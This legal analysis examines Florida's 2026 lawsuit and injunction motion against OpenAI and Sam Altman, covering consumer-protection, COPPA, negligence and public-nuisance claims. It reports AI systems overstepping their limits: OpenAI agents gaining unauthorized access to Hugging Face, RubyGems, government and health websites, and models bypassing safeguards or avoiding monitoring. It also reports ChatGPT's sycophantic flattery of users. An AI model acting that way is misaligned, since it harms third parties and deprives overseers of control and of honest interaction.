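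Section 230's protection does not cover content that a company helped create or develop. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Joshi argues in advance that the law does not protect OpenAI because ChatGPT communicates directly with users and performs analysis for them, instead of passively storing what others have posted. She also argues that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information that trains the chatbot.

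Her first reason is the better one. ChatGPT generates each answer, and no outside author supplied the text that Ikner read. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content of this kind, although his remark was not a ruling. OpenAI has some basis for arguing that the answers merely repackage other people's information, because much of a chatbot's training material comes from other people. That defense would be stronger for a passage ChatGPT copied word for word from a website.

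OpenAI could also raise Section 230 as a defense in a state prosecution. The statute exempts federal criminal law but not state criminal laws that conflict with it. In 2012, in a case brought by the website Backpage, a federal judge in Washington State relied partly on Section 230 to block a state criminal law on sex advertisements. To overcome this defense, Uthmeier would need a court to treat ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own words. But that finding would make it easier for OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects the answers as speech.

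## The state's civil lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, six weeks after opening the criminal investigation. He does not have to prove criminal intent in the civil suit, and some of his claims do not require proof that ChatGPT injured a particular person. No state had previously sued Altman and his company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

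Uthmeier filed the Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) in the circuit court of Highlands County, a largely rural area of central Florida. He makes ten claims against five OpenAI companies, names Altman in nine of the claims, and demands a jury trial. Lawyers from Keller Postman, a private plaintiffs' firm, signed the complaint alongside the state's lawyers. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the claims is valid.

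### The allegations and their sources

The complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website that describes the chatbot as "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier responds, "Not so." The claims that follow are allegations, which OpenAI can dispute.

The state's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They make every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they have grounds to think it true but no firsthand knowledge of it. The complaint's 128 footnotes cite OpenAI's own publications, academic studies, other people's lawsuits and many news reports. More than 20 cite a single New Yorker article about Altman from April 2026, and none cites a document OpenAI produced under subpoena. Much of the state's evidence is secondhand for now, which is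 common at the start of a lawsuit, and the state can demand internal records later.

The marketing allegations have the firmest support because many of them quote OpenAI. The company claimed on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and it describes safety on its website as "core to our mission". Uthmeier also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage a user's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. As evidence of mistakes, he cites an international study involving the BBC in which about 45 percent of chatbot answers about the news contained errors.

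OpenAI can argue that "core to our mission" is too vague to be true or false, and that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice on its chat screen that it can make mistakes. The claim about teenagers is more specific, so a jury could test it against evidence.

Uthmeier alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check. He says the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it, and that parents receive alerts only if they and their child have chosen to link their accounts. He gives no source for these statements, though they should be easy to check. He cites a medical journal article that reported that 20 percent of preteens, and 9 percent of children aged 8 and 9, use chatbots, but those figures cover AI chatbots in general. He does not mention that OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building software to estimate whether a user is under 18.

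When it announced the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. Citing a report in the online magazine Futurism, he quotes an employee who complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the testing was "squeezed", but cites no source.

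The complaint describes GPT-4o's sycophancy as a deliberate way to prolong conversations, collect training data and sell subscriptions. Uthmeier relies partly on a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". He also cites a Toronto Life article about Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their exchanges. Brooks bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he would need one to develop the theory.

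This is good evidence that ChatGPT flattered people, but weaker evidence that OpenAI designed it to do so for money. OpenAI has admitted that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide features prominently in the complaint, died two weeks before that update. To connect sycophancy to his death, the state would need evidence about earlier versions of the model.

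Uthmeier also alleges that ChatGPT misleads users into confiding in it by using human-like language, including "I", displays of emotion and claims to be a friend. He cites a Psychology Today article about an experiment in which people in text conversations judged an OpenAI model to be human more often than they did the actual humans. The participants did not know which partner was the machine, but ChatGPT users know they are talking to one. The argument is more persuasive for young children, who may not understand the difference between a machine and a person.

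The alleged harms range from bad medical advice to murder. Besides the FSU shooting, the Florida cases include the 2026 deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised Hisham Abugharbieh on how to dispose of bodies and change a car's identification number, but he cites no source for this. Many of the other cases happened outside Florida, including in Texas, Maine and British Columbia. For several deaths, he relies on unproven complaints filed by bereaved families.

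He also alleges that ChatGPT damages users' ability to think, citing an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who used a chatbot to write essays showed weaker neural connectivity while writing than those who didn't. The experiment had only 54 participants, so it cannot show that ChatGPT has caused lasting decline across Florida. A second MIT study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier, but the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

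### The ten counts

| Count | Claim | What the state must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unfair practices under FDUTPA | The practices offend public policy and are immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious; or they cause substantial harm that consumers cannot avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices under FDUTPA | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms grossly favored OpenAI |
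| 3 | Deceptive practices under FDUTPA | Statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| 4 | Unfair practices under FDUTPA, based on COPPA | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 in breach of COPPA's rules |
| 5 | Negligence | The defendants owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused harm |
| 6 | Gross negligence | Their carelessness also showed conscious disregard for life or safety |
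| 7 | Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT is a product with an unreasonably dangerous design that caused harm |
| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | ChatGPT is a product, and harm resulted from the lack of an adequate warning about a risk the defendants knew or should have known |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | OpenAI knowingly made a false statement about something important so that people would act on it, and they did so to their cost |
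| 10 | Public nuisance | The defendants unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the general public |

The deception count is probably the state's best. To get a fine or an injunction, Uthmeier needs to show only that the message was likely to mislead, not that specific Floridians read an advertisement and trusted it. Much of his evidence also comes from OpenAI's own marketing.

Uthmeier pleads unfairness under both the older, broader test and the stricter modern one, which weighs harm against benefits. That protects him if the judge chooses the modern test, but he would have to show that ChatGPT's harms outweigh its usefulness to the millions of Floridians he says use it. He would have a better chance if he applied the test to a single design choice, such as the lack of age checks, because OpenAI would have to defend that choice instead of the whole product.

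The unconscionability count looks weaker. The Florida Attorney General argues that users must accept ChatGPT's terms without negotiation, which helps show that they lacked a meaningful choice. But under Florida law he must also show that the terms are unfair, and on this point he cites misleading safety claims and missing safeguards without identifying an unfair term. Elsewhere he alleges that people can start using ChatGPT before they see or agree to any terms.

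In the fraud count, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. But a company that only should have known was careless, which is not fraud. Florida's court rules also require plaintiffs to describe a fraud in detail, and this count does not name any Florida parent or teenager who relied on OpenAI's assurances.

In the negligence and product liability counts, Uthmeier seeks damages for harm to the state and its citizens. OpenAI could argue that injury claims belong to the people who were injured, several of whom have already sued. Uthmeier contends that the attorney general may bring common-law claims whenever the public interest requires it. Although its ruling does not bind Florida judges, a New Hampshire court allowed a similar suit in July 2025, when it refused to dismiss most of that state's claims against a social media company.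 According to Gibson Dunn's *Balancing Support for Federal Frameworks with Enforcement Autonomy* (2025), the claims included negligence and strict liability for allegedly addictive features, and the court held that the state could sue to protect the health of its residents, particularly minors.

### How the state uses COPPA

A breach of COPPA can also violate FDUTPA, which treats a violation of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a violation of the act. Uthmeier can therefore ask a Florida court to apply the federal children's privacy rules without suing under the federal statute.

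COPPA requires online services to give parents written notice of the data they collect from children under 13 and to obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting it. They must also let parents review the data and refuse its further use. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI does none of this. He says that the company starts collecting information as soon as someone begins a conversation, even without an account, and that ChatGPT's memory feature stores account holders' personal details for later use.

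These duties apply to a service that is directed to children or whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. Uthmeier relies on actual knowledge, which he infers from widespread reports that children use ChatGPT. That may not be enough, because the phrase ordinarily means knowing that a particular user is a child. He also alleges that children can get an account by entering a false date of birth, but OpenAI could say that it did not know their real ages. Conversations with ChatGPT may provide better evidence. If a user mentioned being in fourth grade and OpenAI's systems stored that, the state could argue that the company knew the user was a child.

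OpenAI could also invoke the clause in COPPA that preempts inconsistent state rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the clause does not bar state claims that enforce the same standards as COPPA. Florida's claim appears to be such a claim, though Florida's courts do not have to follow the decision.

### What the penalties could amount to

FDUTPA's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation applies only to willful violations. To prove willfulness, the state only needs to show that the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General does not specify the number of violations, but alleges that "tens of thousands" of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13.

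Suppose that 20,000 of those children have accounts and that the state proves a willful breach of COPPA's rules for all of them. The maximum penalty would still depend on what the judge counted as one violation:

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for the company's whole practice | 1 | $10,000 |
| One for each account | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Two for each account (no notice and no consent) | 40,000 | $400 million |
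| One for each conversation, at 50 per account | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

FDUTPA penalizes the willful use of an unlawful "method, act, or practice", which could support several ways of counting violations. OpenAI could describe its data collection as one continuing practice, while the state could call each collection from a child a separate act. Counting one violation per account seems most natural, because OpenAI had to notify each child's parents and ask for their consent.

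The judge could also impose much less than the maximum. The US Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this limit applies to the states. A penalty of several hundred million dollars is still realistic. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay a $375 million penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as...* (2026). A penalty of that size would be a small fraction of OpenAI's value, which Uthmeier puts at more than $850 billion.

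Besides penalties, the state seeks a permanent injunction that would require OpenAI to follow COPPA's rules for children under 13 and to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also seeks compensation, triple and punitive damages, and legal costs, but cites no law that allows triple damages. The request for punitive damages may be premature, because Florida law requires a plaintiff to show a judge some evidence before claiming them. The June complaint did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

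### The claims against Altman personally

Under Florida law, corporate officers are liable for wrongful conduct in which they personally took part, but not simply because they run the company. In FDUTPA cases, courts also consider whether an officer knew of the practice and had the power to control it. Uthmeier alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and personally chose which features went into the product.

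Uthmeier's most important allegation is that safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o and that Altman "personally overruled them". If true, this would connect Altman directly to the release of a model that Uthmeier blames for several deaths. But the complaint does not cite a source for the allegation. Its next sentence quotes an employee about planning the launch party, and the quote does not show who made the decision. The state will probably need emails or testimony from people who were involved.

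Some of the complaint's other claims about Altman are better sourced. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote publicly when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing The New Yorker, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI promised that team 20 percent of the company's computing power but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. He also alleges that Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, when the panel had not approved all of them. Altman's public warnings that AI could end the world help show that he knew it might be dangerous, although they were mostly about systems far more powerful than ChatGPT.

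These allegations may help prove that Altman knew about safety problems. They do not by themselves show that he deceived consumers in Florida, since misleading a board of directors is not the same as misleading the public. Uthmeier also includes even less relevant material about Altman's management of an earlier start-up, his departure from the investment firm Y Combinator, and colleagues' opinions of his honesty. Courts generally do not allow evidence of bad character to prove that someone acted wrongly on a particular occasion, so a jury might never hear much of this material.

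Altman can also argue that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction over an out-of-state chief executive who was sued for negligence over decisions he had made for his company outside Florida. The court left an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Uthmeier may have to rely on the third count's allegations of knowing deception to use that exception, because he did not name Altman in the fraud count.

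### The dispute over which court should hear the case

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July 2026. A company can often do this when it and the plaintiff are citizens of different states, but a state government does not count as a citizen for this purpose. OpenAI therefore had to show that Florida's claims arose under federal law.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI argued that the COPPA count brought the whole lawsuit into federal court and that applying COPPA to its kind of AI service raised a novel question. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. President Trump appointed her in 2020, and she later dismissed the criminal case against him over classified documents.

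Uthmeier had prepared for this argument by stating in the complaint that he was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaiming any federal claim. On 10 July his department asked Cannon to send the case back to state court. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reported that the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case. The state also asked for its legal costs and argued that the alleged COPPA violations were only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). That last argument works well for the suit as a whole, but less well for the fourth count, which rests on COPPA alone.

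COPPA allows state attorneys general to sue under it directly, but Florida had good reason not to. In an earlier case against Meta, a federal judge held that a direct COPPA claim generally had to be filed where the defendant is located, as Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reported. A direct claim against OpenAI would therefore probably have had to be filed in California. By suing under FDUTPA instead, Uthmeier could invoke the same federal rules before a Florida judge and jury.

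A claim under state law can belong in federal court in two unusual situations, and neither helped OpenAI:

- *The claim depends on an important federal question.* The question must be disputed and necessary to the outcome, and it must matter to the federal system as a whole. Hearing the case in federal court must also not upset the division of work between federal and state courts. A mere reference to a federal statute is not enough.
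- *Complete preemption applies.* Congress has replaced a whole area of state law so thoroughly that courts treat any claim in it as federal, whatever the plaintiff calls it. The Supreme Court has found this in only a few areas, such as employee benefit plans and the interest rates charged by national banks.

Cannon sent the case back to Highlands County in September. She held that she lacked jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on the violation of a federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (10 September 2026). Federal law generally bars appeals from such an order.

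Her ruling decided only which court should hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that ordinary preemption bars the fourth count. The removal delayed the case by about ten weeks, far less than the nearly 17 months Florida spent on the same kind of dispute with Snap. On 28 September, back in state court, Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

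### OpenAI's defenses and the hardest claims to prove

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have asked the Highlands County court to dismiss the suit. The company will probably repeat the arguments Law360 reported from the FSU victims' cases, including that ChatGPT is not a product. It can also raise the free speech and Section 230 defenses involved in those cases.

The state will have serious difficulty proving causation on the negligence and product liability counts. It must connect something OpenAI did wrong to a particular kind of harm in Florida. When a user commits murder, OpenAI can argue that the killer's own decision caused the death. Suicide raises a similar problem, although a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable teenager is easier to blame than one that answers a factual question. For addiction and mental decline, the state would need evidence that ChatGPT, rather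 than another service or an existing illness, affected Florida's users. On the failure-to-warn count, the state must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm. A warning would hardly have stopped a man planning a shooting, but it might have led parents to keep a child off the service.

Causation matters less to the deception count because the state can win a fine or an injunction without proving that the deception led to a death. FDUTPA excludes compensation for deaths and injuries, so Uthmeier has to seek it through the other counts.

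To win on strict liability, the state must show that ChatGPT is a product. The Florida Attorney General asserts this in a single sentence in each of the two strict liability counts, but the COPPA count depends on ChatGPT being an "online service". ChatGPT can perhaps be both, and Florida lets plaintiffs plead alternative theories, but OpenAI will certainly point out the tension. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was defective when it left the defendants' control, which is the usual wording for physical goods such as cars and drills. But ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls or rents, and the company can change it at any time.

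The federal ruling in *Garcia*, which separated defects in a chatbot app from the ideas the chatbot expressed, gives the state some support. The lack of age checks is more clearly a defect in the app than an answer about guns. If the judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product, Florida's law on what counts as a defect is fairly favorable to the state. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, without proving that a safer design was available. This would help Uthmeier, whose main suggestion for a safer ChatGPT is to remove the harmful features.

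Public nuisance is the most ambitious of the ten claims. The doctrine traditionally dealt with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, which interfere with something everyone has a right to use. Uthmeier relies on Florida statutes that let the attorney general sue to end a nuisance. He defines a nuisance broadly, as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Under that definition, almost any dangerous product with many users could qualify.

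States and local governments made similar arguments against makers and sellers of opioid painkillers. They won large settlements, but in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover the making, marketing and selling of lawful products. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute barred two counties' nuisance claims against pharmacy chains. Florida settled its own opioid claims for more than $3 billion, so its appeals courts did not decide the question.

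An older Florida case, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), may be a bigger obstacle. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, which included a nuisance claim. The trial judge had reasoned that companies are not liable for a nuisance they do not control, and the appeals court criticized the county for trying to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida trial judges must normally follow such a decision unless their own district's appeals court has ruled differently.

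Uthmeier can distinguish the gun and opioid cases because OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT after people start using it. OpenAI can change the chatbot's behavior for every user or close a dangerous user's account, while a gun maker cannot change a pistol it has already sold. He can also cite New Mexico's case against Meta. Tom's Hardware reported that the state won a public nuisance order worth $567 million in August 2026, in addition to the jury's penalty. That decision shows that a court may apply the doctrine to an online service, but the court applied another state's law. OpenAI's control over ChatGPT also does not address the other objection in *Penelas*, that a judge should not use a nuisance suit to regulate an industry.

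## The request that a court halt OpenAI's model development

On 28 September 2026 Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Sam Altman in the Highlands County lawsuit. The injunction would bind the company before any trial. His most ambitious request is that OpenAI stop work on new AI models unless an outside body has approved its safeguards. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have held a hearing or ruled on the motion.

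The request to halt development drew most of the attention, but Uthmeier also asked for several orders he has a better chance of getting. A judge could refuse the halt and still restrict how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT or collects children's data.

### The orders Florida seeks

Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes six requests:

1. OpenAI must not develop new AI models without independent safety guardrails.
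2. It must keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.
3. It must not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.
4. It must not misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy.
5. It must change ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language.
6. It must stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Uthmeier wants the court to restrain both OpenAI and Altman, at least on model development and minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

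The requests on children's data and misleading claims are the most conventional. They largely repeat the permanent relief the Florida Attorney General sought in the June complaint, and they add little to what COPPA and FDUTPA already require.

The two requests about ChatGPT's manner would be harder to write into a court order. ChatGPT says "I" in many kinds of replies, including refusals, so a ban on first-person language would affect a large share of conversations. A ban on prolonging conversations would require a judge to distinguish questions meant to keep a teenager talking from questions ChatGPT needs to ask before it can help. *Remedies for Robots* (2019), by legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, discusses this kind of difficulty. Someone has to translate a judge's words into instructions for a machine, and a system that learns may satisfy those instructions in ways nobody wanted.

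The requested halt would last until guardrails are in place, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Asks Judge to Stop OpenAI Model Development Over Safety Risks* (2026). Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), quoting a report by Ars Technica, gives the state's wording as "third-party approved safety guardrails". Florida has no agency that approves AI safeguards, so an order would have to name the third party or set out a way of choosing one.

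### The incidents and the training pause

Uthmeier's case for urgency rests mainly on incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision. He cites several in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits:

- *Hugging Face.* In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A coalition of states wrote to OpenAI in August demanding transparency, and Alabama then subpoenaed the company.
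- *RubyGems.* OpenAI's agents attacked this service, which distributes software components to programmers.
- *US government websites.* Agents attempted to hack several of them.
- *Australia.* An agent gained unauthorized access to a health department site, apparently the Medicare statistics portal that Stan mentions.

He also relies on a news report published two days before the motion. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior, far more than the dozens publicly known. In some, models bypassed safeguards or tried to avoid monitoring. Most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

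The state says that some of the incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). If the state can prove that, it has a good argument for outside checks, because a company cannot report or correct behavior it has not noticed.

Some of this evidence would be easier to use in court than the rest. Walker and Lotz note that OpenAI has described several cases of models bypassing their restraints, and a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it. A newspaper's account of what unnamed people said is hearsay, which a judge would normally exclude if OpenAI objected. To prove that there were tens of thousands of incidents, Uthmeier would probably need internal records or a witness from one of the companies.

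The incidents also have only a loose connection to the lawsuit. The June complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, whereas Alabama's account of the Hugging Face breach concerns an experimental model. None of the four named targets is a Florida company or agency. Any harm to Floridians from the incidents is much less direct than a Florida teenager's suicide, though Uthmeier could answer that Floridians depend on the same software and federal websites as everyone else.

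Shortly before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Walker and Lotz report that the company planned to resume only after adding more safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning changes that bring a model's behavior closer to what its developers intend. Uthmeier can cite the pause as an admission that the danger was serious and as evidence that OpenAI can stop training without collapsing. OpenAI can reply that no order is necessary because it dealt with the problem voluntarily. Courts are often wary of that argument because a company that stopped voluntarily can start again.

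Uthmeier relies on different evidence for the orders on minors. He quotes the reaction of a researcher, Imran Ahmed, to testing ChatGPT: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." Ahmed's group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published the tests in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, and the group classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. The result is troubling, but the group campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. It also ran the tests before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, and a judge would want to know how ChatGPT treats teenagers now.

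### Calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's reply

Uthmeier presents the halt as something OpenAI has already requested. The state's lawyers wrote that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast", a reference to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew bind him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down".

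The state cites three sources from the AI industry. OpenAI's essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 industry employees both call for enforced slowdowns of advanced AI development if necessary, according to Slashdot. The third is a statement by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

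These statements are good evidence that informed people inside the industry take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone there wanted this order. The statements all came before the motion, and Christiano, as the state quotes him, describes a risk without proposing a remedy. People who support an enforced slowdown also usually assume that it would apply to every leading developer. Altman took a similar position in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models.

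OpenAI made the same distinction in its reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

This view is persuasive as policy. If the court stopped only OpenAI, its rivals would keep training, and some customers and researchers would move to them, so the risk of a dangerous model might hardly fall. Uthmeier's own evidence supports this, since the report of tens of thousands of incidents concerned Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

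The argument that stopping OpenAI alone would have a limited effect is much weaker as a legal defense. A court can bind only the parties to a lawsuit and those acting with them, and a company that breaks the law cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors do the same. Uthmeier could sue other developers later. But a judge must also decide whether an injunction would serve the public interest, and its limited effect matters to that decision.

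OpenAI also commits to very little in its reply. Congress had passed no general AI law, and Florida's House had twice declined to act on the governor's bill, so a company waiting for industry-wide rules could have waited a long time.

### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

Florida judges treat a temporary injunction as an exceptional measure because it restrains a defendant who has not yet lost the case. A plaintiff normally has to show four things:

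- It has a substantial likelihood of winning.
- It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not put right later.
- It has no adequate legal remedy, such as damages.
- The order would serve the public interest.

The state can get an injunction more easily than a private plaintiff can. FDUTPA authorizes an injunction against anyone who is likely to violate the act and does not mention irreparable harm. In *P.M. Realty v. City of Tampa* (2000), a Florida appeals court held that judges presume irreparable harm, and ignore other remedies, when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (a state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare). If the Highlands County judge applies this rule, Uthmeier has to prove only that he will probably win and that the order would serve the public.

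OpenAI could ask the judge to apply a stricter test, citing *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a federal labor agency seeking a temporary order had to satisfy the traditional test because Congress had not clearly replaced it. The decision concerned federal courts, so a Florida judge does not have to follow it.

Even under the easier test, the presumption covers only harm from the violation that the state has shown to be likely. If Uthmeier shows that OpenAI probably misled parents about safety, the judge could presume that the misleading statements are causing irreparable harm, but not that an unreleased model will attack a power grid.

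Under Florida's court rules, an injunction must describe the forbidden acts in enough detail that the defendant can tell what it may not do. The plaintiff must also normally post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order proves to have been wrong. A judge can excuse the state from posting a bond, but might then be more cautious about issuing an order that could cost OpenAI billions of dollars.

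Uthmeier filed the motion almost four months after suing, and judges often take delay as a sign that a plaintiff's need is not urgent. He has a reasonable explanation, because the case did not return from federal court until September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The Hugging Face breach also happened after he sued.

### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

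The ban on minors is closely tied to the June complaint's allegations about children and age checks, and it concerns a finished product and users in Florida. The claim that the lack of age checks is an unfair practice is a plausible basis for winning the ban, particularly under the older test of unfairness.

He also has a strong argument about harm even without the presumption. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, no later payment can undo the death. The main uncertainty, as with the negligence claims, is causation.

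OpenAI's best answer is that a complete ban on minors' use goes too far. HB 3, the state's social media law, lets 14- and 15-year-olds hold accounts with a parent's consent and does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds. The governor's failed AI bill would have let a minor of any age use a companion chatbot with parental consent. A ban on all minors would be stricter than either, even though many teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork rather than companionship. A judge would also be imposing a rule on chatbots after the legislature had considered a milder one and failed to pass it.

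The ban would also raise free speech questions because it would keep minors from receiving information and would probably require adults to prove their age. Uthmeier's position improved in October, when the Eleventh Circuit found that HB 3 would likely survive a First Amendment challenge. Florida's state courts do not have to follow that federal court, but they would probably give its reasoning weight. The comparison is imperfect because the judges were considering a statute that defined in detail the services it covered, not an order against a single company.

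To comply, OpenAI would have to determine its users' locations and ages. It can estimate location from an internet address, although a teenager can disguise the address with widely available software. Estimating age is harder. If OpenAI's software wrongly classed 2 percent of adults as minors, 20,000 of every million adult users in Florida would lose access until they proved their age.

A judge who accepted most of the state's case might therefore order something narrower than a ban, such as age checks, parental consent and alerts to parents about self-harm. Those measures would address the failures Uthmeier alleges and give an appeals court less to object to.

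### Halting development

FDUTPA offers Uthmeier some support for the broader order. Besides ordinary injunctions, the act lets a court impose "reasonable restrictions upon the future activities of any defendant" to keep it from engaging in the same type of endeavor. It also lets a court appoint a magistrate or receiver, who could supervise the choice of an outside safety reviewer, so a judge would not have to assess AI models alone.

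Florida would have difficulty connecting that power to a violation. FDUTPA prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in "trade or commerce", which it defines by activities such as advertising, offering and providing goods or services. Training a model is none of these. OpenAI does not offer a model to consumers until it releases it, and it may never release some experimental models. If OpenAI has deceived people about ChatGPT, the natural remedy is an order to stop deceiving them.

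Uthmeier therefore relies heavily on public nuisance. In the motion, the state's lawyers call OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Florida's nuisance statute lets the attorney general seek a temporary injunction, but the legislature wrote it for property. It covers a "building, booth, tent, or place" that annoys the community or injures its health, and lets a judge restrain activities on the premises. Uthmeier would have to persuade the court that an AI model or its developer fits those words. *Penelas*, which upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, would also make a trial judge reluctant to regulate an industry through a nuisance case.

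His evidence of future harm is also less certain. The state's lawyers wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. In expressing the scale of their fear, they also conceded that neither event had happened. A Florida judge must find that harm is likely before granting a temporary injunction, but a disaster can be worth preventing long before anyone can show that it is likely. A legislature has much more freedom to act against a small chance of a very large loss.

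A further obstacle is that Uthmeier did not ask for a halt to development in the June complaint. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary injunction should not deal with matters wholly outside the issues in the case. That decision does not bind a Florida court either, but the principle is common. The state could remove much of the problem by amending its complaint to add the agent incidents and request a permanent restriction on development.

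A judge writing such an order would have to say which of OpenAI's regular updates make a model "new". The order would also need an exception for safety fixes. Developers correct dangerous behavior partly by training a model further, so a complete ban on training could prevent OpenAI from making the safety improvements that Florida wants.

A more limited order would avoid several of these problems. The judge could bar OpenAI from offering any future model to people in Florida until an independent reviewer had examined it. That would regulate a product sold to Floridians, which is what FDUTPA is for. But it would not address damage caused by an experimental agent while it is still inside the company, as in the Hugging Face breach.

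### Whether a Florida court can restrain work done in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Before the court in Highlands County can order the company to do anything, the court must have personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant.

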